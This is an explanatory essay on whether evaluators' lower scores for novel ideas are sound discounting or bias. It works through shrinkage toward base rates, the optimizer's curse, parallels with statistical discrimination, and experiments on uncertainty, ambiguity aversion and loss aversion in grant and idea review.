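# Novelty penalties: sound discounting of uncertain ideas or bias against the new

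## What it means to mark down a novel idea

A novelty penalty is the amount by which evaluators score novel ideas lower, or select them less often, than familiar ones that are otherwise comparable. It can arise wherever people choose among ideas before knowing how they will turn out, such as on grant panels, at journals, in firms deciding which products to develop and, more recently, in automated research systems that check ideas for novelty before pursuing them. Complaints about timid funders are common. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found them in the popular press, Congressional testimony and *Nature*, but they found surprisingly little evidence that peer review punishes risk taking, and even less that society would gain from bolder funders.

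Suppose reviewers are scoring two grant proposals on the same disease. Both are clearly written and come from competent laboratories, and their budgets match. One extends a line of work that the reviewers know well, and the other combines two fields for the first time. The reviewers give the familiar proposal 7 out of 10 and the novel one 5. The two-point difference alone doesn't show whether they made a mistake. If proposals like the novel one usually achieve less, a careful reviewer should give it a lower score, and a colleague who gave both a 7 would be wrong. To call the lower score a mistake, one has to say what the score was for and what it should have been.

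### Novelty and how researchers measure it

Novelty here means how far an idea departs from existing work. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) defines it in much the same way and separates it from later influence, since a very new paper can have little later influence. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) stresses that a paper is novel only relative to some body of prior work, so an idea familiar to engineers can be new to cardiologists.

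Many measures of novelty define a new idea as an unusual combination of old ones. In a randomized grant experiment at a US medical school, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs (66 for a proposal with 12 keywords) that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Other researchers look for rare pairings among the journals a paper cites, or analyze the text itself. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), a text-based measure agreed with experts' novelty tags better than an older measure based on cited references did. Zhao and Zhang found no generally recognized method, other than peer review, that works across disciplines.

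One way to measure novelty is to ask people. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, describes a contest in which over 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers and thirty teams tried to predict the ratings; an AI system came closest. But such ratings may reflect more than novelty. Liu and Zhai studied the novelty scores that reviewers gave to papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. Among the papers that reviewers agreed were most or least novel, high scores went with acceptance and low scores with rejection in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. Reviewers may partly be calling good papers novel. A study that used these ratings to look for a novelty penalty would therefore probably find none, however reviewers actually treat unfamiliar ideas. Keyword pairs are a crude measure,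 but they do not depend on whether the reader liked the paper.

### Penalty, discount and excess

In the example above, the novelty penalty is two points. Suppose now that the funder supports many proposals of both kinds, waits ten years and grades the results on the same ten-point scale. The familiar projects average 7 and the novel ones 6. That one-point difference is the warranted discount, the part of a novelty penalty that matches a real difference in expected outcomes. What remains is the excess penalty:

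excess penalty = novelty penalty − warranted discount = 2 − 1 = 1

The excess can also be negative. If the novel projects had averaged only 4, the warranted discount would have been 3 and the excess −1. The reviewers would then have overrated the novel projects even though they marked them down.

Both the novelty penalty and the justified discount are averages over a class of ideas, so the outcome of one novel project, even a Nobel Prize, does not show whether reviewers marked novelty down too much. Subtracting the discount from the penalty is also hard in practice. Boudreau and colleagues point out that a proposal's quality is hard to establish even after the research is done, and that scientists drop between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. Reviewers in their study gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, but the researchers could not rule out that such proposals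 have worse prospects on average.

### Four things "mistake" can mean

The simplest mistake a reviewer can make is to misjudge the odds of success. For example, reviewers might think that one novel project in twenty succeeds when the true figure is one in ten. Economists face the same problem when they study discrimination against groups of people. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) separate three reasons why evaluators treat groups unequally: a dislike of the group, an accurate belief about it, and an inaccurate belief about it. An inaccurate belief can easily be mistaken for either of the others, but fewer than 7% of the papers in their review of the field considered it. A low score for a novel proposal is just as ambiguous, because the reviewer could be right about the odds, wrong about them, or averse to the proposal for some other reason.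 The distinction matters because better data on outcomes could correct a false belief but might not reduce a dislike.

A reviewer may also judge the odds correctly but mark an idea down out of dislike for the chance of failure. This is a mistake only if the reviewer's principal, the person or body the reviewer decides for, does not share that dislike. A funder with hundreds of largely independent projects can absorb failures that would end a single scientist's career, so it has less reason to favor safe projects. In the mock evaluations reported in *Peer review*, a study of how reviewers weigh risk, a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. But the reviewers' own tolerance for risk did not predict their scores, so personal timidity is not an obvious explanation. It can also be unclear who the principal is. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that officials answer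 to politicians and may feel pressure to show steady success, while the public might benefit more from many failures and an occasional major success.

Even when each reviewer judges well, a panel can go wrong in combining their scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader write in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically decide on a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 10, 10 and 4, and another 8, 8 and 8. Both average 8, which hides that two experts thought the first proposal outstanding. A panel that insists on consensus will reject it. Whether that is a flaw depends on why the reviewers disagreed. If the one who gave the 4 was the only one to spot a fatal error, the panel was right to reject the proposal. The flaw is clearer when reviewers react unevenly to each other's opinions. Azoulay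 and Greenblatt cite research suggesting that committee members lower their scores after seeing colleagues' negative assessments more than they raise them after seeing positive ones. That would lower the average for any proposal that divides opinion, even if the initial assessments balanced out.

The remaining possibility is that reviewers score a novel idea accurately, but the score serves the wrong goal. In an invented example, a familiar project will certainly produce a result worth 5, while a novel one has a one-in-ten chance of producing a result worth 40 and otherwise produces nothing. The novel project is worth 4 on average, so reviewers who score by the average rightly rank it lower, and the excess penalty is zero. But a funder who wants results worth 40 will never get one from the familiar project, so the fault lies in what the funder asked reviewers to score, not in reviewer bias.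 Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, observe that real research outcomes are also heavily skewed, with many modest or null results and a few major leaps, and that a failed project usually costs its budget and leaves the field where it was.

### Why novelty is not the same as risk

A common defence of the penalty is that novel work is risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether scientists can complete a project successfully. The results may be unfavourable, the experiment may prove too difficult, or a rival may finish first. An idea can be startling even when there is little doubt that a test of it will work.

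The bacterial theory of ulcers is the standard example. In the early 1980s most physicians believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers and that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive for long. This view was sensible, as the philosopher Thagard (1997) explains in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, because people with more acid were more likely to get ulcers, and drugs that reduced acid healed them, although the ulcers often came back. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, and Barry Marshall, a physician still in training, proposed that a bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* was responsible. A specialist who heard Marshall speak in 1983 thought the idea was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard". The Australian gastroenterology society accepted 59 of 67 submissions for its meeting that year but rejected Marshall's. The editor of *The Lancet* then had trouble finding reviewers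 who agreed that the full paper was important, according to a 2005 article in the Medical Journal of Australia, *The Helicobacter story illustrates some of the human hallmarks of revolutionary research*.

Testing the idea, however, took ordinary hospital equipment and existing drugs. Warren and Marshall studied 100 patients and found the bacterium in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. Marshall also swallowed a culture of it and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. That famous experiment did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers, because gastritis is not an ulcer. A trial in the mid-1980s with 100 infected ulcer patients provided better evidence. Thagard reports that after twelve months, ulcers had returned in 84% of the patients who still carried the bacterium and in 21% of those who did not. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended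 antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

Reviewers in 1983 had grounds for thinking the hypothesis false. But whether a hypothesis is true and whether a project can find out are separate matters, and here a modest trial could give a useful answer either way. A reviewer who marked the work down as risky would have mistaken the strangeness of the claim for difficulty in the test. (The case is also a winner picked out in hindsight. It gives no idea how many equally strange claims were simply wrong.)

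Franzoni (2023) notes in *Funding risky research* that many risky lines of research are old, and are risky precisely because they have failed so often. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of James Allison, who spent years on an antibody meant to free the immune system to attack cancer. Related treatments had meanwhile disappointed or caused serious harm, and drug companies had lost interest, so the risk for Allison was in carrying on. US regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Reviewers therefore cannot judge a project's risk from its novelty, and in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data on NIH grant renewals, the two even went in opposite directions.

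### Base rate, signal noise and spread of true value

The appropriate size of the discount depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the base rate, the share of ideas of a given kind that succeed, known before anyone examines the particular idea. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that executives have to manage more than 3,000 ideas to secure one commercial success. A manager who knows this has good reason to doubt the next idea before reading it. The base rate for novel science is harder to find, partly because many failed attempts are never published.

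Signal noise is random error in an evaluator's estimate of an idea's merit. In the medical-school experiment, differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores and differences between reviewers for 19%. Much of the remaining 55% looks like noise.

The spread of true value is how widely the real merit of ideas of one kind varies, as distinct from noise, which is error in judging that merit. A faulty bathroom scale that gives one person three different weights shows noise, while a sound scale that gives three people different weights shows spread. Reviewers' scores running from 2 to 9 could come from either. Noise is a reason to distrust a high score for a novel idea and fall back on the base rate, whereas spread is a reason to believe the score, because some of the ideas really are that good. Novel ideas may well have more of both. On spread, *The geography of novel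 and atypical research* (2025) cites an earlier finding that novel combinations drew fewer citations on average, but with higher variance.

There are three main views of the novelty penalty. The first is that evaluators should score novel ideas lower because they succeed less often and are harder to judge. The second is that the penalty is a bias, because evaluators mark novel ideas down further than the outcomes justify. The third is that evaluators estimate the odds correctly but are wrong to favor ideas with the best average outcome when the largest gains come from a few rare successes.

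## The case that the penalty is a correct use of base rates

A reviewer's impression of a proposal's merit is partly wrong. If impressions of novel ideas are less reliable than impressions of familiar ones, the reviewer should trust them less and give more weight to how such ideas usually turn out. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of its class.

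### How far to trust a reading

Take a class of ideas, such as all proposals that extend an established line of work. Their true values have average m and standard deviation t (roughly, the typical distance from the average). The reviewer cannot see an idea's true value, v, and has only a reading, s, which equals v plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero, so the reviewer neither overrates nor underrates ideas on average. The standard deviation of the errors, e, is the signal noise.

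The gap between the reading and the class average then splits in two:

s − m = (v − m) + (s − v)

Here v − m is a real difference in merit and s − v is the reviewer's error. If the error doesn't depend on the merit, the two variances add up, and readings vary around m with variance t² + e². Real merit contributes t² of that total. So the share of the gap that the reviewer should expect to be real is

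k = t²/(t² + e²)

and the best estimate of the idea's value is

best estimate = m + k(s − m)

No other straight-line rule has a smaller average squared error. When merit and errors both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, Bayes' rule gives exactly this estimate. A perfect reader has e = 0, so k = 1 and the estimate equals the reading. As e grows, k falls towards zero and the estimate moves towards m.

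Suppose that two proposals both strike the reviewer as an 8, in a field where ideas average 5 and t = 1. One is familiar and fairly easy to judge, with e = 1. Half of its three-point gap above the average is probably real, so the reviewer's best estimate is 6.5. The other is novel and harder to judge, with e = 2. Only a fifth of its gap is probably real, so the best estimate is 5.6. The reviewer thinks novel ideas are just as good on average and applies the same rule to both proposals, but still rates the novel one 0.9 points lower.

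If both proposals had struck the reviewer as a 3, the order would reverse, with the novel one at 4.6 and the familiar one at 4.0. A reviewer has the same reason to distrust a poor first impression of a novel idea as a glowing one.

| Idea | m | t | e | k | Estimate if s = 8 | Estimate if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Novel, harder to judge | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
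| Novel, harder to judge, merit more varied | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Novel, harder to judge, lower average | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The discount can be severe. With these numbers, a hard-to-judge novel idea with a perfect reading of 10 ends up at only 6.0, the same as a familiar idea with a reading of 7.

This penalty can also vanish. If novel ideas are twice as hard to judge but their merit also varies twice as much, k returns to 0.5 and the estimate to 6.5. The blogger titotal makes the same point about charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). The discount depends on the ratio of error to true spread, so uncertainty alone does not justify marking something down. A lower class average, however, lowers the estimate for a novel idea whether the reading is good or bad.

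People probably find novel ideas harder to judge. According to the University of Utah, Wayne Johnson found that opinions varied more when a film or company was more unconventional. But disagreement among raters is evidence only about e, and the size of the discount also depends on t.

### What noise can and cannot explain

Across a whole class the errors cancel, so the readings average m. The average estimate is then m + k(m − m), which equals m for any k. Adjusting for noise lowers good readings and raises poor ones by amounts that balance. If beliefs about the class are correct and the readings are unbiased, noise alone therefore cannot lower the average score of novel ideas.

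For the medical-school experiment described above, Boudreau and colleagues reasoned that if reviewers far from a proposal's field simply saw its quality less clearly, their scores would be less precise but no lower on average. The same reasoning applies to novelty, yet the most novel proposals in the experiment did get lower scores on average. Anyone who defends those scores as a use of base rates has to hold that highly novel proposals really are worth less on average. The other possible explanations are risk aversion and bias.

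Selection is different, because funders care about one end of the distribution. Suppose a funder supports every idea whose best estimate is above 6, and that novel and familiar ideas have the same average and spread of true value, as in the first two rows of the table. About 8 in 100 familiar ideas clear the bar, but only about 1 in 100 novel ones do, because reviewers can't tell which novel ideas are good and their estimates for nearly all of them stay close to 5. If the bar were at 4, 99 in 100 novel ideas would pass, compared with 92 in 100 familiar ones.

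Most funders set a high bar, and more competition strengthens the novelty penalty. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers receive more information about candidates from one group than from another. As the number of candidates per job rises, the probability that the better-understood group gets every job approaches 1.

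Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, prove a related result about a journal editor who wants only good papers and knows more about the authors in an established research programme than about those in a new one. Even though both programmes produce equally good work, either the editor will accept a larger share of the established programme's papers, or the papers accepted from it will be better on average. Both happen if the distributions are normal and the acceptance rate is below one half.

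Heesen and Romeijn think that science benefits from a variety of research programmes, and that journals should counteract the effect even though each of the editor's decisions is sound. They are objecting to the editor's goal and do not dispute the estimates.

### The optimizer's curse

The base-rate view looks strongest when we consider what happens if evaluators don't shrink their readings. Suppose the same funder supports everything the reviewers read as 7 or higher. Nothing changes for familiar ideas, since a reading of 7 corresponds to an estimate of 6, and about 8 in 100 still pass. But 19 in 100 novel ideas now pass, many because the reviewers' errors happened to favour them. The novel ideas that pass have an average true value of 5.6, compared with 6.3 for the familiar ones. Taking every reading at face value, though it seems open-minded, therefore fills the programme with novel projects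 that turn out worse than the reviewers expected.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They describe an executive who is skeptical when her analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected return, though their analysis looks fair. They show that her skepticism is justified, because someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse in auctions is closely related: the highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated the prize the most.

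*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimated value is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The evaluator therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as the truly best one. Since the error on the truly best option averages zero, the overestimate of the chosen option averages zero or more.

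In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best appears to be worth 0.85 on average. This overestimate, called the optimizer's curse, rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best one is easier to spot, but it shrinks less than the original paper reported. After a reader found a mistake in the simulation, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart. In that case the decision maker still picks the best option 73% of the time.

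If all the options come from the same class and their estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the estimates but doesn't change their order. The funder should expect less from the winners but still pick the same ones. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog article about the 2006 paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's draw, five of the nine labels read more than 50 and the highest read 60, so anyone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

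To see how often this leads to a bad choice, titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 15 well-understood programs with 15 speculative ones. The true effects had the same average and spread in both groups, but the errors were four times as large for the speculative programs. The top estimate belonged to a speculative program 93% of the time, and choosing between the two groups' front-runners this way was wrong about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programs altogether would have saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage, with k = 0.8 for the well-understood programs and 0.2 for the speculative ones, did slightly better still. The evaluator then chose a well-understood program 90% of the time and was right in 75% of cases. (titotal notes that the results would change if speculative programs had a higher average or a wider spread, and on that point the simulation can't help.)

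Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, prove a version of this for hiring and college admissions. When a selector takes unbiased scores at face value and accepts fewer than half of the candidates, the group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places. Requiring equal selection rates for both groups then raises the average quality of those selected. In research funding, this would mean a quota to protect familiar ideas, the opposite of what critics of peer review usually ask for. But the result assumes that the selector ignores the difference in noise, and experienced reviewers may already allow for it.

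### The parallel with statistical discrimination

Economists have argued about the shrinkage rule for half a century in the study of statistical discrimination, which Fang and Moro define as the use of an easily observed trait, such as race or sex, as a stand-in for something relevant that the decision maker can't observe. In 1972 Edmund Phelps proposed a model in which an employer sees a worker's test score and group, and pays what the worker is likely to be worth. The employer may pay workers with the same score differently because one group is less productive on average (the last row of the table) or because the test is less accurate for that group (the second row).

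Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, use the same formula for the employer's estimate and call k the reliability of the test. They argue against Phelps that a less accurate test is not economic discrimination, because two groups with equal average ability still earn equal average pay. To produce a gap, they had to add an assumption to the model, such as risk aversion or a hiring cut-off, which works like the funder's bar.

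After a reading, some uncertainty about the idea remains, with variance t²e²/(t² + e²). In the worked example, this is 0.5 for the familiar idea and 0.8 for the novel one. An evaluator who dislikes uncertainty and subtracts one point for each unit of variance would put the novel idea a further 0.3 points behind at every reading, which lowers the average score of novel ideas. But Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could explain wage gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent between workers with the same schooling, partly because large firms can insure themselves against the occasional bad hire. A large funder can similarly spread its risk across many projects. Risk aversion may be reasonable for a small funder, but it doesn't change expected outcomes, so any part of a novelty penalty that comes from it is excess.

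The comparison with workers also explains why great discoveries were so often rejected at some point. Aigner and Cain show that when one group has a lower average, its ablest members earn less than equally able members of the other group, even from an employer who makes no mistakes, a result they call profoundly disturbing. The same thing happens to ideas. A novel idea truly worth 8, from the class in the last row of the table, will get an average estimate of 4.8, while a familiar idea worth 8 gets 6.5. A novel idea truly worth only 2 gets 3.6 on average. Correct reviewing therefore routinely undervalues outstanding novel work and overvalues weak novel work, and these errors balance out. A rejection like that of Marshall's ulcer abstract is to be expected from good reviewers as well as biased ones.

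The moral objection is weaker for ideas than for people, because a hypothesis isn't wronged by being judged on the failures of other hypotheses, as a job applicant can be when judged on the failings of strangers. The scientist who has spent years on the hypothesis might still have a fair complaint.

The discount can also help create the base rate used to justify it. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before employers test them. Employers give less weight to a less accurate test, so workers whose group is tested less accurately gain less from training and do less of it. Their investment is proportional to k. With the values in the table, they would invest only 40% as much as the others and end up less productive on average, although the groups started out equal. Scientists may respond in the same way. If reviewers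 barely react to the quality of a novel proposal, its author has less reason to spend another six months on pilot data, and novel proposals will be worse on average, as the discount assumes.

### Which base rate, and who knows it

The estimate for the hard-to-judge novel idea gives the reading a weight of 0.2 and the class average, m, a weight of 0.8. A one-point error in m therefore shifts the estimate by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for a familiar idea. The rule relies most on the base rate in cases where people are least likely to know it.

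One difficulty is that every idea belongs to many classes. In 1983 a reviewer could have classed Marshall and Warren's ulcer work as a claim that contradicts settled medical opinion, or as an inexpensive study that uses ordinary hospital equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that contradictory claims average 3 and inexpensive studies average 6. With k = 0.2, a reading of 8 becomes 4.0 in the first class and 6.4 in the second. Both classifications are accurate, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

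The choice has consequences in real data too. When Azoulay and Greenblatt compared the most and least disruptive tenths of NIH grants, the most disruptive ones had a renewal rate 11.1 percentage points lower. For scientists who had pivoted furthest from their earlier work the gap was 6.9 points. Novel grants, by contrast, had higher renewal rates. A reviewer who wanted to learn from this record would draw opposite lessons depending on whether a new proposal counted as disruptive or as novel. (Renewal is itself a decision by reviewers, so these figures are not success rates.)

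A reviewer who tries to judge each idea on its own merits still relies on classes, because a reading of 8 is informative only in light of how other ideas with that reading have done. Aigner and Cain raise a similar issue in a footnote, where they ask whether a person's test score is an individual trait or a fact about everyone with that score.

A better answer is to use the narrowest class that has a useful record, and to shrink its average towards that of a broader class. Suppose that four earlier projects of a narrow kind averaged 7, that the broader class averages 5, and that the uncertainty in the four-project average is as large as the typical difference between narrow classes. Then k is one half, so the two averages get equal weight and the estimate for the narrow class is 6. This method works when there are a few comparable cases, but it helps less when an idea has none. Boudreau and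 colleagues note that for highly novel research it is hard to assign probabilities at all before someone runs the experiment.

Ben-Haim, an engineer, raises the same objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. He suggests choosing the option whose estimate exceeds the minimum acceptable result by the most, measured in units of its likely error. Suppose a familiar idea has an estimate of 7 and an error scale of 1, and a novel one has an estimate of 9 and an error scale of 2. If the funder needs a result of at least 4, the familiar idea is safer, with a margin of 3 error units against 2.5 for the novel one. If the funder needs at least 6, the novel idea is the better choice, with a margin of 1.5 against 1. This method needs no base rate, but someone still has to say how large the errors are and what counts as good enough.

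Even with the right class, reviewers may not know its numbers. They need m, t and e, but they see only scores, whose variance is t² + e². If scores for novel ideas have a variance of 5, that could mean t = 1 and e = 2, or t = 2 and e = 1. With m = 5, the best estimate for an idea scored 8 is 5.6 in the first case and 7.4 in the second. Several independent reviews of each proposal can help to separate t from e, because reviewers' disagreement about a single proposal comes from error. Averaging four independent reviews also cuts e from 2 to 1, which would give the novel idea in the worked example the same estimate as the familiar one. This fails if the reviewers share a mistake, as gastroenterologists did because they had all learned that the stomach is too acidic for bacteria.

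Evaluators also risk applying the discount twice. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment. titotal warns that a further correction for the optimizer's curse would partly count the same doubt again. Similarly, a grant reviewer may mark a proposal down for being hard to judge, and a program officer may then prefer a safer project for the same reason.

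Aigner and Cain expected markets to correct mistaken beliefs about groups, because an employer who undervalues good workers loses them to competitors. A public funder faces much less of this pressure. If it underestimates novel ideas, it keeps its budget, and it rarely finds out what the proposals it rejected would have achieved.

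## The case that the penalty is a bias

If reviewers mark novel ideas down only because of base rates and signal noise, their scores should change only when the evidence about an idea changes. Much of the case for bias comes from experiments in which researchers change something irrelevant, such as the reviewers' mood or the wording of the odds, and the scores change too. At least one set of scores must then be wrong, and researchers can tell this without waiting ten years for the projects to finish. But this method doesn't show which set is wrong, and even the lower scores could be too generous.

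### Discomfort with uncertainty

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, asked why organizations say they want creative ideas but then reject them. They suspected that people have a bias they don't admit to, which emerges when they feel uncertain. In their first experiment, they told 28 participants that they might receive extra pay through a random lottery, and made no such offer to another 45. The lottery was unrelated to any idea and was meant only to make people feel uncertain, which a pilot study confirmed it did.

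All 73 then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words using two keys. In one round, words about creativity, such as "novel", share a key with unpleasant words such as "vomit", and words about practicality, such as "useful", share the other key with pleasant words such as "cake". The pairings swap in another round. People who sort faster with the first pairing supposedly have worse associations with creativity than with practicality. A positive score meant a bias against creativity, and a negative score meant a bias in its favor.

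The lottery group averaged 0.15 and the others −0.23, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers asked directly about attitudes to creativity, the groups did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, 70 students wrote an essay defending the claim that every problem has only one correct solution, which was meant to make them less tolerant of uncertainty. Another 70 defended the claim that every problem has more than one. The first group scored 0.07 on the implicit test and the second −0.16. Both groups then rated the creativity of a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to cool the foot and reduce blisters. The first group gave it 5.1 out of 7 and the second 5.8.

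These results show less hostility to creativity than they first seem to. With 28 people and a standard deviation of 0.54, an average of 0.15 is not clearly different from zero, and neither is the 0.07 in the second experiment. Uncertainty removed a preference for creativity, but it may not have created a dislike of it. The test also only compares creativity with practicality, so people who feel uncertain may just value practical things more, which would not be irrational.

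Implicit bias also explains little of the difference in the shoe ratings. In the researchers' statistical model, the "one solution" essay lowered the ratings by 0.64 points, and still by 0.56 points once they took implicit bias into account. About seven-eighths of the effect therefore came about in some other way. A more basic problem is that the students rated one novel product and no familiar one. If the essay had made them harsher about everything, the results would look the same. They also rated how creative the shoe was, whereas a funder wants to know what an idea is worth. (Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford suggested in *Idea Evaluation*, published in 2007, that people may underestimate the originality of highly novel ideas. That would fit the low ratings, but reviewers who don't notice that an idea is novel can't be penalizing it for novelty.)

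Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, got similar results with a different method. They showed each of 192 South Korean students one of three film clips: a frightening scene from *Paranormal Activity 3*, a news report about child abuse that was likely to cause anger, or a cheerful wedding. Fear usually comes with a sense of uncertainty, while anger and happiness don't. The frightened students showed more implicit bias against creativity and rated the ideas they saw as less creative, though their stated attitudes toward creativity were no more negative. This supports Mueller and colleagues on the role of uncertainty, but the study had no neutral clip, so anger and happiness may have raised the ratings instead of fear lowering them.

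Usefulness is closer to what funders care about. Hattori, Yamakawa and Miwa (2024), in *Moderating Effect of Novelty Seeking Trait on the Usefulness Undervaluation Bias*, asked 211 people in Japan to rate the novelty and usefulness of 18 stationery products. The more novel a product seemed, the less useful people thought it was. This link was slightly weaker among people who enjoy new experiences. But the researchers had deliberately made a third of the products novel and not very useful, so even perfectly accurate ratings would have shown a negative link. Without an independent measure of usefulness, nobody can tell how much of the link was bias. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that rating novel products as less useful may be a reasonable rule of thumb.

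People favor novelty in some settings. In the group brainstorming sessions described in *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity*, participants were more likely to vote for highly novel ideas than for others, although this preference was weaker in groups made up entirely of experts. Voting for an idea during brainstorming doesn't commit anyone to paying for it, so the preference might not hold when people decide what to fund.

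In *The Originality Ostrich Effect*, which reports studies with 7,940 participants, creators expected that aiming for novelty would give them better ideas, but other people rated those ideas as worse. The ratings alone can't show whether the raters were biased or whether aiming for novelty really does produce worse ideas. In *What Makes an Idea Risky?*, Keith, Freier and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier research that had directly examined the common assumption that people see novel ideas as risky.

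### Unknown odds

Even a calm reviewer can avoid an idea because its odds are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic demonstration of this ambiguity aversion in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player wins a prize for drawing a particular color. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the winning color is red or black, but no belief about the second urn can justify both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think that fewer than half the balls in the second are red, and so should prefer the second urn when black wins.

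The same test would work for research projects. Suppose familiar projects succeed 10% of the time and nobody knows the success rate of novel ones. A reviewer who would rather bet on a familiar project to succeed may think the novel one has a lower chance. If so, the reviewer should prefer the novel project when betting on failure. A reviewer who picks the familiar project for both bets is reacting to the unknown odds, and that part of the penalty is unrelated to expected outcomes.

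Craig Fox and Amos Tversky showed in 1995 that ambiguity aversion depends heavily on comparison. They asked Stanford students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by guessing the color of a chip before drawing it from a bag. Students who priced two bags together offered about $24 for the one with a known fifty-fifty mix and $15 for the one with an unknown mix. When separate groups priced only one bag each, both groups offered about $18. If reviewers behave the same way, a panel that compares novel and familiar proposals side by side will penalize novelty more than one that considers each proposal separately. Fox and Tversky also found that people were less willing to bet on their own judgment after hearing that experts were answering the same question. Reviewers working outside their own field may be similarly reluctant to rely on their judgment.

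Ellsberg did not think it foolish to avoid the unknown urn, and reviewers have a further reason to be cautious. The player in his game can bet on either color, so whoever filled the urn can't easily rig the bet. A reviewer can only bet on success, and the person who wrote the proposal knows more about its weak points. It makes sense to be wary of a bet offered by someone better informed. This applies to familiar proposals too, but reviewers can check those more easily, so some extra caution about novel ones may be warranted.

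### Losses judged one at a time

Even a reviewer who knows the odds may weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied which bets a group of graduate students would accept, and estimated that the typical student weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

Take an idea that costs 2 to develop and returns 30 with a probability of 10%. One time in ten it makes a gain of 28, and otherwise it loses 2. Its expected gain is

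0.1 × 28 − 0.9 × 2 = +1.0

An evaluator who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily gets

0.1 × 28 − 2.25 × 0.9 × 2 = −1.25

and refuses the idea. The same evaluator would accept a familiar idea that costs 2 and always returns 3, which also gains 1 on average. Since the expected outcomes are equal, the warranted discount is zero, and the whole difference of 2.25 between the two valuations is excess.

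Now suppose the evaluator considers 100 independent ideas of the novel kind as one bundle. The bundle costs 200 and loses money only if six or fewer ideas succeed, which happens about 12% of the time. Gains offset most of the individual losses before the evaluator weighs the result, so the bundle is worth +94 even to someone this averse to losses. Evaluated one at a time, the same 100 ideas add up to −125. Even a bundle of nine ideas is just acceptable.

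| What the evaluator considers | Expected gain | Chance of losing money | Value with losses weighted 2.25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | +1 | 90% | −1.25 |
| Nine ideas | +9 | 39% | +0.3 |
| 100 ideas | +100 | 12% | +94 |
| 100 ideas, success rate either 5% or 15% | +100 | 39% | +63 |

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that organizations make this mistake because they treat each decision as if it were the only one they will ever face. The economist Paul Samuelson had earlier described a colleague who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A grant panel that scores proposals one by one, without looking at the funder's other projects, can easily do the same, rejecting risky proposals that would be worth funding as a group.

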